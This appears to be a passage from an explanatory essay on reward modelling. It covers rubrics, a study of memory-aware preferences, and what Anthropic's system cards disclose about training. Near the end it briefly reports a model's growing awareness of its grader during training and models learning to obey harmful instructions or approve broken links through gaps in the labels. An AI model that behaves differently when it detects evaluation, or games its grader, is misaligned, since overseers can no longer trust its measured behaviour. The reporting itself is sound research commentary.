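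**Rubrics** extend the idea to tasks without an answer key. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 points for naming the dangerous symptom, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for plain language. A response that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7 out of 10. Each criterion is easier to judge than overall quality, and a developer can see which ones a response met. But people still choose the weights, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the method depends strongly on how well the judging model applies the criteria.

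People can write rubrics directly, but several recent methods extract them from comparisons. *PReMISE* (2026) lists four, including Inverse Constitutional AI, which compresses a set of human preferences into a few written principles, and Auto-Rubric, which needs only a few preference pairs. These methods use human comparisons to find the rubric, and an AI system then applies it to as many responses as training requires.

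### A task where the users have to judge

Some comparisons are hard to replace, for example when an assistant remembers earlier conversations. A user who once asked for explanations suited to their profession may not want every later answer to mention their job. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, researchers generated pairs of responses to participants' own past questions, one generated with access to the participant's personal memories and one without. The study's data comes from 87 people.

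Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the response with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the instructions encouraged the model to personalise wherever possible, those figures changed to 34.6% and 49.3%. An AI judge that could read the same memories chose the personalised response much more often than the participants did. It predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%.

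The researchers then combined a rubric with human choices. A language model read small batches of labelled pairs and proposed criteria that might explain them, such as whether a response made unwarranted assumptions about the user. One run had 12 criteria after duplicates were merged. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the participants' choices to weight each criterion. It correctly predicted the preferences of people outside its training data 72.8% of the time.

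Even a perfect predictor would fall well short of 100%, because participants repeated only 73.9% of their strong preferences when asked again. Suppose each answer matches a person's settled preference with probability p, independently of the other answer. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.739 when p is about 0.85. By this rough estimate, the best possible accuracy is about 85%, and the rubric model closed about half the gap between the AI judge and that limit. The study is small, with 291 clear preferences for training and testing, and the estimate is based on only 46 repeats.

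The same reasoning applies wherever quality depends partly on the user's own reaction, as it does with tone, humour or the right amount of detail. These can't be checked against an answer key, and an outside judge has to guess how the user would react. Human comparisons are also still needed to test the substitutes. Without the participants' choices, the researchers would not have known that the AI judge overvalued personal details.

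### What Anthropic discloses about present practice

Anthropic still used human comparisons in 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card for the previous models, published in June, has the same wording. Both cards also say that training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant that behaves according to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have.

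Written principles can guide the feedback used in training, as in *Constitutional AI*, or the model can be trained on documents about them. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes training models on AI-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. These texts resembled ordinary pretraining documents rather than examples of good answers. Training on them improved the models' alignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

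Automatic grading has its own problems. In the June card, Anthropic reports that the model's awareness of its grader increased during training and varied between groups of coding tasks. It was lower in conditions resembling ordinary use.

Neither card's introductory account of training gives the number of comparisons or explains how Anthropic weighs human choices against AI labels, automatic checks or written principles. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the June models, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. A newer model appeared in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers the same part of its card under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary". Anthropic still collects human preferences, but these sources do not show how much its models depend on them. One company's practice is also a poor guide to the rest of the industry.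 OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update did not give the relative weights of its reward signals either.

### Practical use and safety, three years later

The assistants of 2022 give the most support to the practical half of the 2019 argument. OpenAI's customers submitted a wide range of writing tasks, and labellers preferred the reward-trained model to one trained only to imitate good answers. The comparison with FLAN and T0 supports the case against relying on tasks that are easy to score, since about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. The later success of checkable rewards narrows that case, because a programmed score can work very well for a mathematical answer even though it is a poor guide to the quality of a summary.

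For safety, the results are mainly evidence about whether people can use language to teach models criteria such as honesty and harmlessness. InstructGPT invented facts less often, and Anthropic's assistant learned to refuse harmful requests. Gaps in the labels also taught the models faults, such as obeying harmful instructions and approving of broken links. Neither project tested the more ambitious hope that a model's explanations would let people supervise work too difficult for them to judge alone.
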